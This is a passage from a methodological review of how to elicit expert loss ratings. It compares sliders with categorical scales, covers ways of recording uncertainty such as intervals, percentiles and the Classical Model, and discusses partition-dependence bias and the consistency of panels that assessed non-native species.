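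*Measurement Reliability, Validity, and Quality of Slider Versus Radio Button Scales* (Bosch, Revilla and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in the Norwegian Citizen Panel, whose members are a random sample of the population. The experiments used a multitrait-multimethod design, in which the same people answer several questions in more than one format. Researchers can then separate a person's opinion from their way of using the format and from random error, which makes the design a better test than reliability alone.

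Sliders and buttons gave similar measurement quality in samples that included a fair number of smartphone users. Without smartphone users, sliders were still acceptable as long as the handle started in the middle rather than on the left. Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers can use sliders without harming their data but don't need to switch to them.

Comparisons with outside measures give mixed results on sliders. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Jonas Haslbeck and others in which people reported their mood six times a day for two weeks, either on seven points or on a slider. The slider ratings generally correlated more strongly with other measures of mental health problems. Sun and colleagues also report that in the study by Leonard Simms and his team, a slider version of a personality questionnaire did worse than the six-option version on several tests of validity. One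 possible reason is that people notice small changes in their mood from hour to hour but can't judge their own conscientiousness as finely. An expert's judgment of an unprecedented loss seems closer to a judgment of conscientiousness.

How people operate a slider also matters. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* reports an experiment on computers, tablets and phones in which sliders that people had to drag led to lower average scores and more missing answers than buttons. The dragged sliders also performed worse than lines on which people clicked a position.

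### Where the handle starts

Most sliders have a handle that people drag from a starting position. Buskirk and colleagues tested four starting positions (left, middle, right and outside the line) as well as ordinary buttons. Their 3,598 respondents answered 22 questions about car insurance. The researchers instructed them to click on the handle if it was already at their answer. If they didn't touch it, the software recorded a missing answer.

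Many people ignored the instruction. When the handle started on the right, they left seven or eight of the 22 questions blank on average. When it started in the middle, they left about seven blank on the five-point scale and four on the 11-point scale. They left far fewer blank with buttons or with the other two starting positions. Most people were satisfied with their insurer, so a handle that started on the right was often already at or near their answer.

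The starting position therefore changed the results. On the five-point scale, people whose handle started in the middle chose the middle option about 85% less often than the other groups. Those who wanted the middle option had apparently left the handle where it was, and their answers were missing from the data. On the 11-point scale, the three central options together were chosen 35% to 45% less often.

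The researchers then replaced each missing answer with the handle's starting position. Most of the differences between formats shrank or disappeared, which suggests that many people had left the handle in place because it already marked their answer. But on two of the three outcome measures for the 11-point scale, this overcorrected and reversed some of the differences. Presumably some people had skipped the question, or had an answer near the starting position and not bothered to move the handle.

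Many survey forms save a slider's starting position as an answer even if the expert never touches it. An expert who skips a question on a 0–100 slider that starts at the midpoint then appears to have answered 50. If the slider runs from $1 million to $1 billion on a logarithmic scale, the data will contain an estimate of about $32 million that nobody made. A cluster of answers at the midpoint can therefore come from the software alone, and the analyst can't tell skipped questions from those where experts deliberately chose the midpoint.

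Requiring people to move the handle prevents the gaps, but the starting position still influences their answers. Buskirk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sellers that had this requirement. People gave more low answers when the handle started on the left and more high answers when it started on the right.

It is safer to show no handle until the person clicks. Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, did this for some of their questions because of evidence that a handle in the middle may split the answers into separate peaks. Starting the handle outside the line also makes it possible to tell skipped questions from answers. However, among people who preferred either sliders or buttons, 35% favoured sliders after using one with an outside start, compared with 43% to 48% for the other starting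 positions.

Bosch and colleagues found a middle start better than a left start for people not using smartphones. This is consistent with the bad results for a middle start, because that study compared the quality of the answers. A design can yield good answers from people who move the handle, while the answers of people who don't are lost or replaced by ones they never gave.

### Time and preference

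In the insurance survey, people typically took 125 seconds to answer the 22 questions with buttons, 134 with a slider whose handle started on the left and 118 with one whose handle started on the right. Only the difference between the two sliders was significant under the study's strict test, and the right-hand group was fast partly because it skipped so many questions.

Preference for sliders depended on the device. Among people who stated a preference, 57% of smartphone users favoured sliders, compared with only 21% of computer users. An expert filling in a long form at a computer therefore has little to gain from a slider.

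### The centre of a slider

Replacing categories with a slider removes the label "moderate", but people can still see the midpoint and attach a meaning to it. Cloos and colleagues studied Norwegian adults who had rated their feelings on sliders four times a day for a month. One item, "I feel happy", ran from "not at all" at 0 to "extremely" at 100. When asked which score meant feeling neutral, 82% of participants chose one between 45 and 55.

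This scale is unipolar, so the result supports the suspicion that people assume out of habit that the centre of such scales is neutral. The question may have encouraged this by implying that some score had to be neutral. On a second, bipolar item ("very bad" to "very good"), 89% placed neutral at the centre.

People who put the neutral point elsewhere tended to put it near their own average for the month, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.73. They apparently took neutral to mean "normal for me". An expert could likewise take the centre of a loss slider as neutral or as typical, and neither reading gives a dollar amount.

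### Round numbers and unsteady hands

People often round their answers on continuous scales, which makes the scales coarser. Sun and colleagues mention people who use only multiples of ten on a 100-point scale, which in effect makes it an 11-point scale. This does little harm to most answers, because rounding to the nearest ten adds an error of only 2.9 points.

Rounding affects the midpoint more, because 50 is a round number by almost any standard. Suppose experts' true positions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they all round to the nearest 10, 10% of them will mark exactly 50. If they round to the nearest 25, 25% will. A panel split equally between these two habits would put 17.5% of its marks at 50 even if no one was avoiding a decision, compared with about 1% if everyone answered to the nearest point.

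Typing a number seems to encourage rounding more than dragging a slider does. *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* (Simas, 2024) reports an experiment for the polling company YouGov in which people who typed their answers in a box used fewer distinct numbers than people with sliders. Their answers were also lower, and less accurate when the question had a correct answer. The lower accuracy is a reason to use sliders, particularly for questions of fact such as the size of a loss.

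The greater variety of numbers is weaker evidence because some of it comes from imprecise slider placement. Cloos and colleagues asked people to set a 0 to 100 slider to exactly 31 in a single attempt. The average was 31.01, and 87% landed between 30 and 32. This is accurate enough for any loss rating, but three experts who all aim for 60 may produce a 59, a 60 and a 61, so identical judgments at a round number will look like different ones.

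Buskirk and colleagues came close to testing whether tick marks and printed numbers attract answers, as one might expect. They showed half their respondents a number at every point on the scale and the rest no numbers. The numbers had no significant effect on how often people chose low, middle or high options, or on how many questions they left blank. However, the sliders had only 5 or 11 positions. A few printed numbers on a line with 101 positions might well attract more marks.

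An advantage of categories is that each one can have a label. Most of the studies that DeCastellarnau reviewed found that answers are more reliable when every point is labeled. A designer can print an amount beside each of six levels, but not beside each of the 101 points on a slider, so the expert has to work out the amounts between the printed ones.

### Why 63 may tell no more than "4 out of 6"

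Suppose the payment expert, after reading new evidence, marks 63 on a slider that runs from $1 million to $1 billion, with equal distances representing equal ratios. Her mark corresponds to $78 million. If the same line were divided into six equal categories, she would have marked 4, which covers $32 million to $100 million. The slider appears to give the regulator a much more exact estimate.

Suppose her marks would have a standard deviation of 10 points if she could judge the same evidence afresh on many different days. About 95% of them would fall between 43 and 83, which corresponds to $19 million and $309 million. The final digit of her 63 would then reflect the day she answered more than her knowledge of payment systems.

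Adding the squares of the errors shows how much the six categories cost:

| Her own noise on each format | Total error, slider | Total error, six categories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 12 points on the slider, 10 on the categories | 12.0 | 11.1 |

With noise of 10 points, the slider reduces her error by only a tenth. If the slider made her judgment slightly less steady, she would do better with categories. The slider would halve her error only if her noise were as small as 3 points, and few experts could judge an unprecedented loss that consistently. These noise levels are invented, but a study of arthritis pain that Sun and colleagues cite gives some evidence that real ones can be large. Patients who chose the same pain category marked a wide range of positions on a line, and the ranges for different categories overlapped.

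Repeating the questions would show how consistent an expert's ratings are. Cloos and colleagues had people rate imagined events, such as losing a wallet, before and after the month of daily surveys. The median change was between 0 and 5 points, so the group as a whole hardly shifted. Individuals may still have been inconsistent, because increases and decreases can offset each other. The median could be zero even if half the people moved up by 20 points and half moved down by 20.

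### From ten questions to one rating

Most of these reliability figures again belong to totals of several questions, in which random errors partly cancel out, and not to single ratings. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, converts the reliability *R* of a total of *n* equally good questions into that of a single question:

*r* = *R* / (*n* − (*n* − 1)*R*)

For the Taiwanese pupils, a reliability of 0.88 for ten questions on a continuous line is equivalent to 0.43 for a single question. On a five-point scale, the equivalent of 0.72 for ten questions is 0.21 for one. More than half of the variation in single answers was therefore random, even in the best format.

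Single ratings lack this cancelling, but the simulated data from the same study suggest that they still do not need much finer scales. After conversion to a single question, the reliability is 0.28 with three options, 0.32 with five, 0.34 with seven and 0.35 on a continuous line. A single answer contains so much noise that removing the last of the rounding hardly helps. Finer categories would help more with experts whose answers are much steadier than the pupils' were.

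With a panel, some of the errors cancel again. If ten experts each have independent noise of 10 points, their average has an error of 3.2 points on a slider and about 3.5 with six categories. This works only if their answers are spread over several categories. If all ten firmly believe the value is 63, they will all mark category 4, whose centre is 58, and averaging can't recover the difference. Averaging also can't remove a bias that the experts share.

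A more basic difference is that questionnaires are meant to find differences between people, such as which pupils like working with machines, while a regulator uses loss ratings to find differences between hazards. If one expert consistently marks higher than her colleagues, a questionnaire's reliability formula counts this as part of what is being measured, but for the regulator it may be only a habit that makes the hazards harder to compare. A slider that brings out such habits could therefore look better in a questionnaire study but do worse on a loss panel.

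The study of punitive damages used a more suitable measure, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between the cases. Researchers could use this measure to compare six categories with a slider by having a panel of experts rate the same hazards on both.

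## Ways to record uncertainty separately from severity

A single mark, whether on a six-category scale or a slider, can't show how sure the expert is. To record her uncertainty as well, she can rate her confidence, mark an interval on the scale instead of a point, estimate low, middle and high amounts, or divide 100 points among the severity levels according to how likely she thinks each one is.

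Suppose three people answer the question about the week-long payment failure. The payment expert still has a belief centred on $30 million, with a wide range. A confident colleague is 90% sure that the loss would be between $25 million and $35 million. A newcomer has no idea and thinks all five levels of the invented scale equally likely. (For him, level 1 starts at $100,000 and level 5 ends at $10 billion.) All three would mark 3 on the original form. The other formats tell them apart:

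| Format | Confident colleague | Payment expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and confidence | 3, "very confident" | 3, "somewhat confident" | 3, "not at all confident" |
| Interval on a slider, $1 million to $1 billion in equal ratios | 47 to 51 | 11 to 87 | 0 to 100 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | $25 million, $30 million, $35 million | $2.2 million, $30 million, $417 million | $0.2 million, $32 million, $5.6 billion |
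| 100 points over five levels | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 2, 23, 53, 21, 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |

### Adding a confidence rating

The smallest change to an existing form is to add a second question, such as "How confident are you in this rating?" In the panel where four experts knew that a hazard would cost more than $1 billion and six had no idea, the six could have reported low confidence. The analyst could then have set their 3s aside, and the median would have been 5 instead of 3.

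A confidence scale has the same problems as other rating scales. "Somewhat confident" may mean 60% to one expert and 90% to another. A severity rating of 3 with low confidence also doesn't show whether the expert thinks the loss could be much larger, much smaller or both.

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, note that a separate question about confidence doubles the number of answers, and that a person's confidence may change between the first answer and the second. They also note that confidence is not quite the opposite of uncertainty. Someone can be completely confident that the faces of a die show the numbers from 1 to 6, although that answer is a range. Similarly, an expert may be confident that the loss from a payment failure ranges from $20 million in February to $80 million in December.

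A more precise question is how likely the loss is to fall in the level the expert marked. The confident colleague would say almost 100%, the payment expert 53% and the newcomer 20%. But these figures depend on where the boundaries between levels are. An expert who is sure the loss would be between $9 million and $11 million would give only about 50%, because the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is in the middle of her range. She would look less sure than the payment expert, although she knows far more.

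### Drawing an interval on the scale

Ellerby and colleagues tested a format in which people draw an ellipse along a line. Its position gives the answer, and its width shows how uncertain the person is or how wide a range the answer covers. Forty people, mostly recruited through the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions on a touchscreen.

The opening questions only checked that people understood the format. Participants read the lifespans of eight kinds of pet from a chart (20 to 30 years for a royal python) and drew them on the line. On average, the midpoints of each person's intervals correlated with those in the chart at 0.97, and the widths at 0.89.

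The next questions tested uncertainty. Participants saw five rows of seven marbles and estimated how many in each row were blue. The researchers hid six marbles in every row, then three, then none, and did this with six different sets. They compared the range each participant gave with the range of blue marbles possible. The correlation was 0.90 for the midpoints of the ranges and 0.75 for their widths.

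The widths grew in full proportion to visible differences between the rows, but only 0.78 times as fast as the share of hidden marbles (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.95). Ellerby and colleagues compare this with the overconfidence that many earlier studies found in people's ranges. The comparison is a little harsh, because their benchmark covered every possible outcome. If each of six hidden marbles has an even chance of being blue, between one and five of them will be blue in 97% of rows, so a person who left out the extremes could have been judging sensibly.

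The results most relevant to the newcomer come from questions about personality. Participants rated how well 12 words described them. Four words were common ("talkative"), four were rare ("garrulous") and four were invented ("brendacious"). Nobody circled the whole line for a common word, but about half the answers for rare words and most of those for invented words covered it. People who have no idea how to answer will therefore often show it if the format lets them. But some participants marked only the centre point for an invented word, which Ellerby and colleagues attribute to habits from ordinary scales.

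Unclear questions also produced wider intervals, as when participants estimated the temperature in England without knowing the month. But an interval can't reveal an ambiguity that the respondent hasn't noticed. One question asked about raising a recycling rate of 10% "by 50%", which could mean a new rate of 15% or 60%. The average interval was three times as wide as for "doubling" the rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Most people settled on one meaning, and only a minority drew an interval covering both. An expert who takes "a failure of the payment system" to mean a national collapse could also draw a narrow interval for the wrong event.

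Participants rated the format 4.5 out of 5 overall. The study didn't compare it with an ordinary scale or check whether people would draw the same intervals again, and none of the questions was about losses. The instructions also didn't specify how likely the ellipse should be to contain the true answer. On a loss form, one expert might draw a range she thinks is 50% likely to contain the loss while another draws a 95% range, so the designer should specify a percentage.

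### Low, best and high estimates

Estimates in dollars or deaths make clear what the line stands for. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible amount, a highest plausible amount and a best estimate. Often she also states how sure she is that the true amount lies between the lowest and the highest. The experts then discuss their differences and answer again in private, and the analyst combines the second set of answers. Ellerby and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they build up a range in several steps than when they give it all at once.

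Since experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. A simple method divides the common confidence level by the expert's, then multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by the result. If the newcomer gives a best estimate of $30 million and is 50% sure that the loss lies between $1 million and $1 billion, the analyst gets a 90% range by multiplying both distances by 90/50, or 1.8. In dollars, the low end becomes 30 − 1.8 × 29, or minus $22 million, which is impossible for a loss. On a logarithmic scale, the range runs from about $66,000 to $17 billion, which fairly represents someone who has no idea how large the loss would be.

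Roger Cooke's Classical Model fixes the percentages in advance. According to Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, experts usually give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their belief. These can be awkward to give when the quantity is a small whole number. In their example, an expert thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower number available for her 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a one in 20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs.

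If an expert thinks that an accident has an 80% chance of killing nobody, her 5th and 50th percentiles for deaths are both zero. Those answers accurately describe her belief, but Excalibur, the software for the Classical Model, requires each percentile to be higher than the last. For such a hazard, it would be better to ask for the probability of any deaths, and then how many there would be if there were any.

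### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A format that records uncertainty is useful only if the experts' stated uncertainty is realistic. Analysts using the Classical Model test this with seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts don't. If an expert's percentiles are realistic, about 5% of the true values will fall below her low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high figures, and 5% above the high figure.

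The calibration score measures how well her results fit these shares. For *N* questions, with expected shares *p* and observed shares *s*, the analyst calculates

2*N* · Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). With 20 seed questions, the scores could be:

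| True values below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

An expert whose ranges miss eight of the 20 true values scores about a hundredth as much as one whose ranges miss four. An expert who misses none by giving enormous ranges loses less on this score, but a second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert's answers by the product. The newcomer would get little weight, and so would a colleague with unjustified confidence, whom the analyst couldn't tell from a knowledgeable one by a confidence rating.

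Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often give good central estimates, but that performance-based weights are better for measuring uncertainty. They acknowledge that some researchers reject the model.

Seed questions are hardest to find for losses without precedent. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers will come out soon after the elicitation, and regard past results from a neighbouring field as a last resort. They describe an elicitation about a parasite that had only recently appeared in a species of oyster. No data existed for that pair, so the seed questions dealt with other pairs of parasites and oysters. Similarly, a regulator who wants estimates of the cost of a week-long payment failure could use seed questions about one-day failures. But Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent fields, so experts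 who score well on one-day failures may not give good estimates for a week-long one.

### Spreading points over the levels

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread 100 points over the severity levels, which lets them express beliefs that the other formats can't show. Suppose the damage depends on whether a backup system works. If it does, the loss will be below $1 million, and if it fails, above $1 billion. An expert who thinks both equally likely can give 50 points each to levels 1 and 5. On a slider she would have to circle the whole line, like the newcomer, and her three percentiles would not show that she had ruled out the losses in between.

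The weakness of this format is partition dependence, the drift towards equal shares. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found an early sign of it in 1978, when they asked novices and experts to judge the likelihood of various causes of problems such as a car failing to start. When they left out specific causes, people added less probability to "all other causes" than the missing causes had received, and gave the rest to the causes still on the list. The usual explanation was that people forgot about causes they couldn't see.

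Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that forgetting was not the whole explanation. In their view, people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe one of the tests, which asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would top the next ranking of business schools. Listing Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single category did not raise its probability, but giving each school its own category raised the total.

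Training in probability does not remove the effect. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who study how to elicit and use such judgments, how many members the society would have in five years. Both forms had five ranges:

| Form | Lowest range | Three middle ranges | Highest range | Median probability of more than 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
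| A | Up to 400 | 200 members wide | Above 1,000 | 12% |
| B | Up to 1,000 | 200 members wide | Above 1,600 | 27% |

One of the five categories on form A was for numbers above 1,000, compared with four of the five on form B. Like the people who reported their television hours, the members may also have taken the ranges as a hint about the likely number.

Another study makes this second explanation less likely. Business students judged where the NASDAQ and the Jakarta stock index would stand at the end of the year. Each index had four categories. In one set, one category covered values of 4,000 or below, and in the other, three did. Each student used the last digit of their own phone number to match the indices to the sets, so they could see that the categories didn't reflect anyone's knowledge of the market. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the median probability of 4,000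 or below was 25% with one category and 75% with three, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four categories would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

### A model of the bias and a worked example

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a combination of the person's own belief and an equal split. For an event that covers *m* of the *n* categories on a form, this can take the form

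*P* = *w* · (*m*/*n*) + (1 − *w*) · *B*

*P* is the reported probability, *B* is what the person believes and *w* is the weight on the equal split. Two forms with different categories are enough to estimate *w*. For the Decision Analysis Society, moving from one category in five to four in five raised *m*/*n* by 0.6 and the answer by 0.15, so *w* is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. The same calculation for the other medians gives:

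| Question | Weight on the equal split | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 0.25 | 9% |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 0.50 | 25% |
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 1.00 | none |

These weights are rough because they come from the medians of different groups, but they fall as knowledge rises. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a similar pattern in an experiment with shapes flashing on a screen. People who had more opportunity to learn how often each shape appeared relied less on the equal split, but still relied on it somewhat.

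Suppose the payment expert also gives the equal split a weight of 0.25. The designer then decides that "above $1 billion" is too vague and splits it into three levels ($1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and more). Her belief stays the same, but her reported probabilities change:

| Loss | Her belief | Reported with five levels | Reported with seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1 million | 2% | 6% | 5% |
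| $1 million to $10 million | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 53% | 45% | 43% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Above $1 billion | 1% | 6% | 12% |

The reported chance of the worst outcome doubles when the designer splits the top level, and even the five-level form gives about four times the chance the expert believes (1.4% before rounding). The probabilities for the middle levels hardly change. The overstatement at the top matters because that level dominates the expected loss. With the same typical losses for the five levels as before (from $0.3 million to $3 billion), her beliefs imply an expected loss of about $123 million, and her reported probabilities imply $259 million.

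The newcomer would put the chance of a loss above $1 billion at 20% on the five-level form and 43% on the seven-level one, so his answer depends entirely on the designer's choice of form. The confident colleague would presumably give 100 points to level 3 on both forms.

The evidence for related effects has held up fairly well. Fox and Rottenstreich found that the wording of a question changed how people divided up the possibilities. Students gave a median probability of 30% that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, but 15% that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned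 framing*, judges the replication a success overall, although most of the effects were smaller than the original ones and two were indistinguishable from zero.

### Attempts to remove the bias

People's probability judgments can still depend on the categories they are given when they state a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports this effect in two studies, although a person with no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%" whatever the categories were.

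Clemen and Ulu propose to use a property of their model that they call interior additivity. The overlapping categories that Taggart and Wilke recommend for weather warnings show how it could help. If an expert gives the chance of a loss above $10 million, there are only two possibilities (above or not), so the equal split is 50%. With a weight of 0.25 on that split, the payment expert would report:

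| Loss above | Her belief | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% | 86% |
| $10 million | 75% | 69% |
| $100 million | 23% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 14% |

Each reported figure contains the same 12.5 points from the equal split, so taking the difference between neighboring figures removes them. The differences are 17, 40 and 16 points for levels 2, 3 and 4, in the same proportions as her beliefs of 23%, 53% and 21%. But the 12.5 points remain in the lowest and highest levels, and the chance of a loss above $1 billion comes out at 14%, which is further from her belief than the 6% she reported when spreading points. An analyst who uses overlapping categories should be wary of the last figure. Many experts would probably write 0% or 1% for an outcome they consider almost impossible, and in that case the model overstates the problem.

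The bias may be harder to avoid in a questionnaire than in an interview. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava and colleagues (2016) found that when experts gave probabilities online or in a workbook, their answers also drifted towards their earlier answers. The order of the questions, and whether they appeared on the same page, changed the amount of bias. This anchoring persisted even with careful design, so they suggest estimating the bias with a model and correcting the answers afterwards. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) also offers a model for separating what people report from what they believe.

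Such corrections need data on the size of the bias. A simple way to get them is to give half the panel five levels and the other half seven, then calculate *w* as in the table above. But in a small panel, real disagreement between the halves could easily hide the effect. If *w* is close to 1, as it was for the Jakarta index, the answers contain no belief to recover.

### Asking experts where the levels should begin

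Points spread over "moderate" and "severe" also mean little unless the experts agree where severe damage starts. A panel can help set that boundary. Ioannou, Rush and colleagues (2015), in *Application of expert judgment to the quantification of a damage scale*, did this for the concrete floor slabs of mid-rise buildings after a fire. They began with three damage states, described in words and ordered by severity. Thirteen international experts then related each state to thresholds on four measures: how much concrete had broken away, how much load the slab could still carry, how hot the steel bars inside it got and how far it sagged.

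The researchers combined the answers with the Classical Model, which gave each threshold an uncertainty range. In most cases the results were more conservative than with equal weights, and the ranges were reasonably narrow. The researchers wanted more work on the load a slab could still carry in all three states, and on the concrete loss and steel temperature at which a slab is beyond repair. The boundary of the worst state was therefore among the hardest to set.

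A regulator could use an uncertain threshold directly. Suppose a panel's median estimate of the smallest "severe" loss is $100 million, with a 90% range from $50 million to $200 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a loss of $120 million has about a two in three chance of counting as severe. With a sharp boundary at $100 million, the same loss would certainly count as severe.

The method works better for damage to concrete than for financial loss, because whether engineers can repair a slab is largely a question of fact. No experiment can show that a loss becomes severe at $100 million. If experts disagree about that threshold, they may have different standards, and scoring them on seed questions won't show whose standard is right. A financial level defined as "the operator can no longer pay its creditors" does have a factual boundary, which specialists can estimate.

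### Time, training and losses without a unit

Some formats require much more work than others. The UK's National Risk Register requires 665 impact judgments. Adding a confidence rating to each would bring the total to 1,330 answers, and spreading points over five levels would require 3,325 numbers. In the Nottingham study, 63 intervals took 30 to 40 minutes, including the instructions. At that pace, 665 would take five to seven hours, but the study asked about marbles, and experts would need longer to judge a pandemic. Full estimates would take weeks, and the Classical Model also requires seed questions.

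Percentiles also require training. Hanea and Nane write that some experts give the same number for two percentiles even after a short course, and analysts then have to explain the problem or contact them again. Workshops for the Classical Model last half a day to three days.

There is little evidence on whether the extra work produces better answers than simpler methods. Bojke, Soares and colleagues reviewed the existing guidelines in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (2021) and found that almost none of the choices the guidelines recommend had empirical support. Their protocol favours asking about observable quantities, which is difficult for a loss such as damage to the right to vote. The number of people turned away from polling stations is observable, but it leaves out those who stayed at home because they were afraid.

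Intervals and points work on a scale without units, but they can mix two kinds of uncertainty. One expert may divide her points between "severe" and "catastrophic" because she doesn't know whether a government would cancel an election, while another divides his the same way because he is sure that it would but doesn't know which word applies. Ellerby and colleagues say that their ellipses can't separate uncertainty about the facts from a range that belongs to the answer itself, and points have the same limitation.

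A designer can avoid much of the confusion between uncertainty and severity by describing each level as an event, such as "the government postpones a national election by more than a year". Experts can then give a probability that it will happen, and past postponements could supply seed questions. The people responsible for the decision would still have to judge whether such a postponement belongs on the same level as a loss of $100 million, which is a question of values.

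## Studies in which several experts rate the same hazard

A regulator who asks five experts to rate the same hazard can see how much their ratings differ, even if nobody knows the true loss. Most of the experiments so far used members of the public, but researchers in several fields have asked professionals to rate the same hazards independently. One of the largest of these studies concerns non-native species, which are plants, animals and pathogens that people have carried to new regions.

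### Eighty-nine specialists and 57 species

In *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species* (González-Moreno, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2019), 89 specialists in biological invasions scored the harm that 57 species could do in Europe. They used 11 protocols, each consisting of a questionnaire and a rule for turning the answers into a final score. Five to eight specialists scored each species, working alone and assuming a likely worst case. This produced 2,614 assessments.

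Four of the protocols had a final score with three levels, five had one with five levels, and two had one with more than five. To compare them, the researchers rescaled all scores so that the lowest possible score was 0 and the highest was 1. They measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For a species whose scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the coefficient is 40%.

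The average coefficient was also 40%. For a species in the middle of a five-level scale, this means a standard deviation of 0.8 levels. All the specialists gave the same score in 10% of the species-protocol combinations.

Protocols with three levels had lower coefficients than those with five (a difference of 0.25, *p* < 0.001) or more than five (0.29, *p* < 0.001), after adjustment for some other features of the protocols. The difference between five levels and more than five was not significant (*p* = 0.27). These results might suggest that fewer levels are better, but reliability in the questionnaire studies usually rose with the number of categories, at least up to a point.

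### Near-agreement that looks like chaos

The highest coefficient in the study was 223%, which six combinations of species and protocol reached. This sounds like extreme disagreement, but it is what results when four of five assessors choose the lowest level and the fifth does not. Suppose the fifth gives a score of *x*. The mean is then *x*/5, and the sum of the squared deviations is

4(*x*/5)² + (4*x*/5)² = 0.8*x*²

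Dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4 (one less than the number of assessors) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.447*x*. The coefficient of variation is 0.447*x*/0.2*x*, or about 2.236, which is the square root of 5. Since *x* cancels out, the coefficient is the same whether the fifth assessor chose the next level up or the top of the scale.

The same marks look very different at other points on the scale, or if the analyst keeps the original codes from 1 to 3:

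| Five marks on a three-level scale | Coefficient, scores from 0 to 1 | Coefficient, codes from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 224% | 37% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 224% | 64% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 37% | 20% |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 91% | 50% |

On the 0 to 1 scale, a panel split between "harmless" and "very harmful" has less than half the coefficient of variation of a panel in which four experts choose "harmless" and the fifth chooses the next level up. If all five choose "harmless", the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined, so the average leaves out species that everyone agrees are harmless. This may be why the researchers report coefficients for only 470 of their 471 combinations.

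Three of the six extreme cases were the tiger mosquito, the western corn rootworm and the tomato leafminer. These species are best known for harming people or crops, but the two protocols involved count only environmental damage, so it would be reasonable for four out of five specialists to give them the lowest score.

The artefact also affects comparisons between protocols. Some protocols take the highest of several impact scores as the final score, which raises the mean and so lowers the coefficient of variation even if the standard deviation stays the same. These protocols did have lower coefficients, but part of the difference may come from the higher mean rather than closer agreement between experts. For a panel rating losses, the standard deviation, measured in scale levels, would be a safer measure because it doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

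### Whether fewer levels bring agreement

The researchers analysed the square root of the coefficient because it suited their statistical model better, but they don't say whether the differences of 0.25 and 0.29 are on the square-root scale. The model's other published figures suggest that they are. With three levels as the baseline, those figures imply an average of about 0.55, which is too high for the coefficients themselves (their mean was 0.40) but plausible for their square roots. Squaring the model's values gives typical coefficients of about 13% for three levels, 37% for five and 42% for more than five. The last two are higher than the first by close to 25 and 29 percentage points, so a reader who ignored the square root would still get the size of the effect about right.

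The square root matters more for another reason. A coarse scale hides small disagreements because two different estimates often fall in the same level. Suppose two experts' estimates are always 10 points apart on a 100-point line, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. With equal categories and scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Levels | Chance that their marks differ | Gap when they differ | Average gap | Average square root of the gap |
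|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The three-level scale produces more ties, but each disagreement covers half the scale, so the average gap is the same on all three scales. Taking square roots shrinks a few large gaps more than many small ones, so the three-level scale looks the most consistent. This could explain some of the reported advantage of three levels, even if the experts' judgments are no better.

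The protocols also differed in much besides the number of levels. The researchers did not assign scale lengths at random to otherwise identical questionnaires, but compared 11 existing protocols that different organisations had designed for different purposes. These were the most and least consistent:

| Protocol | Levels in final score | Questions counted | Expertise required (1 to 5) | Consistency |
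|---|---|---|---|---|
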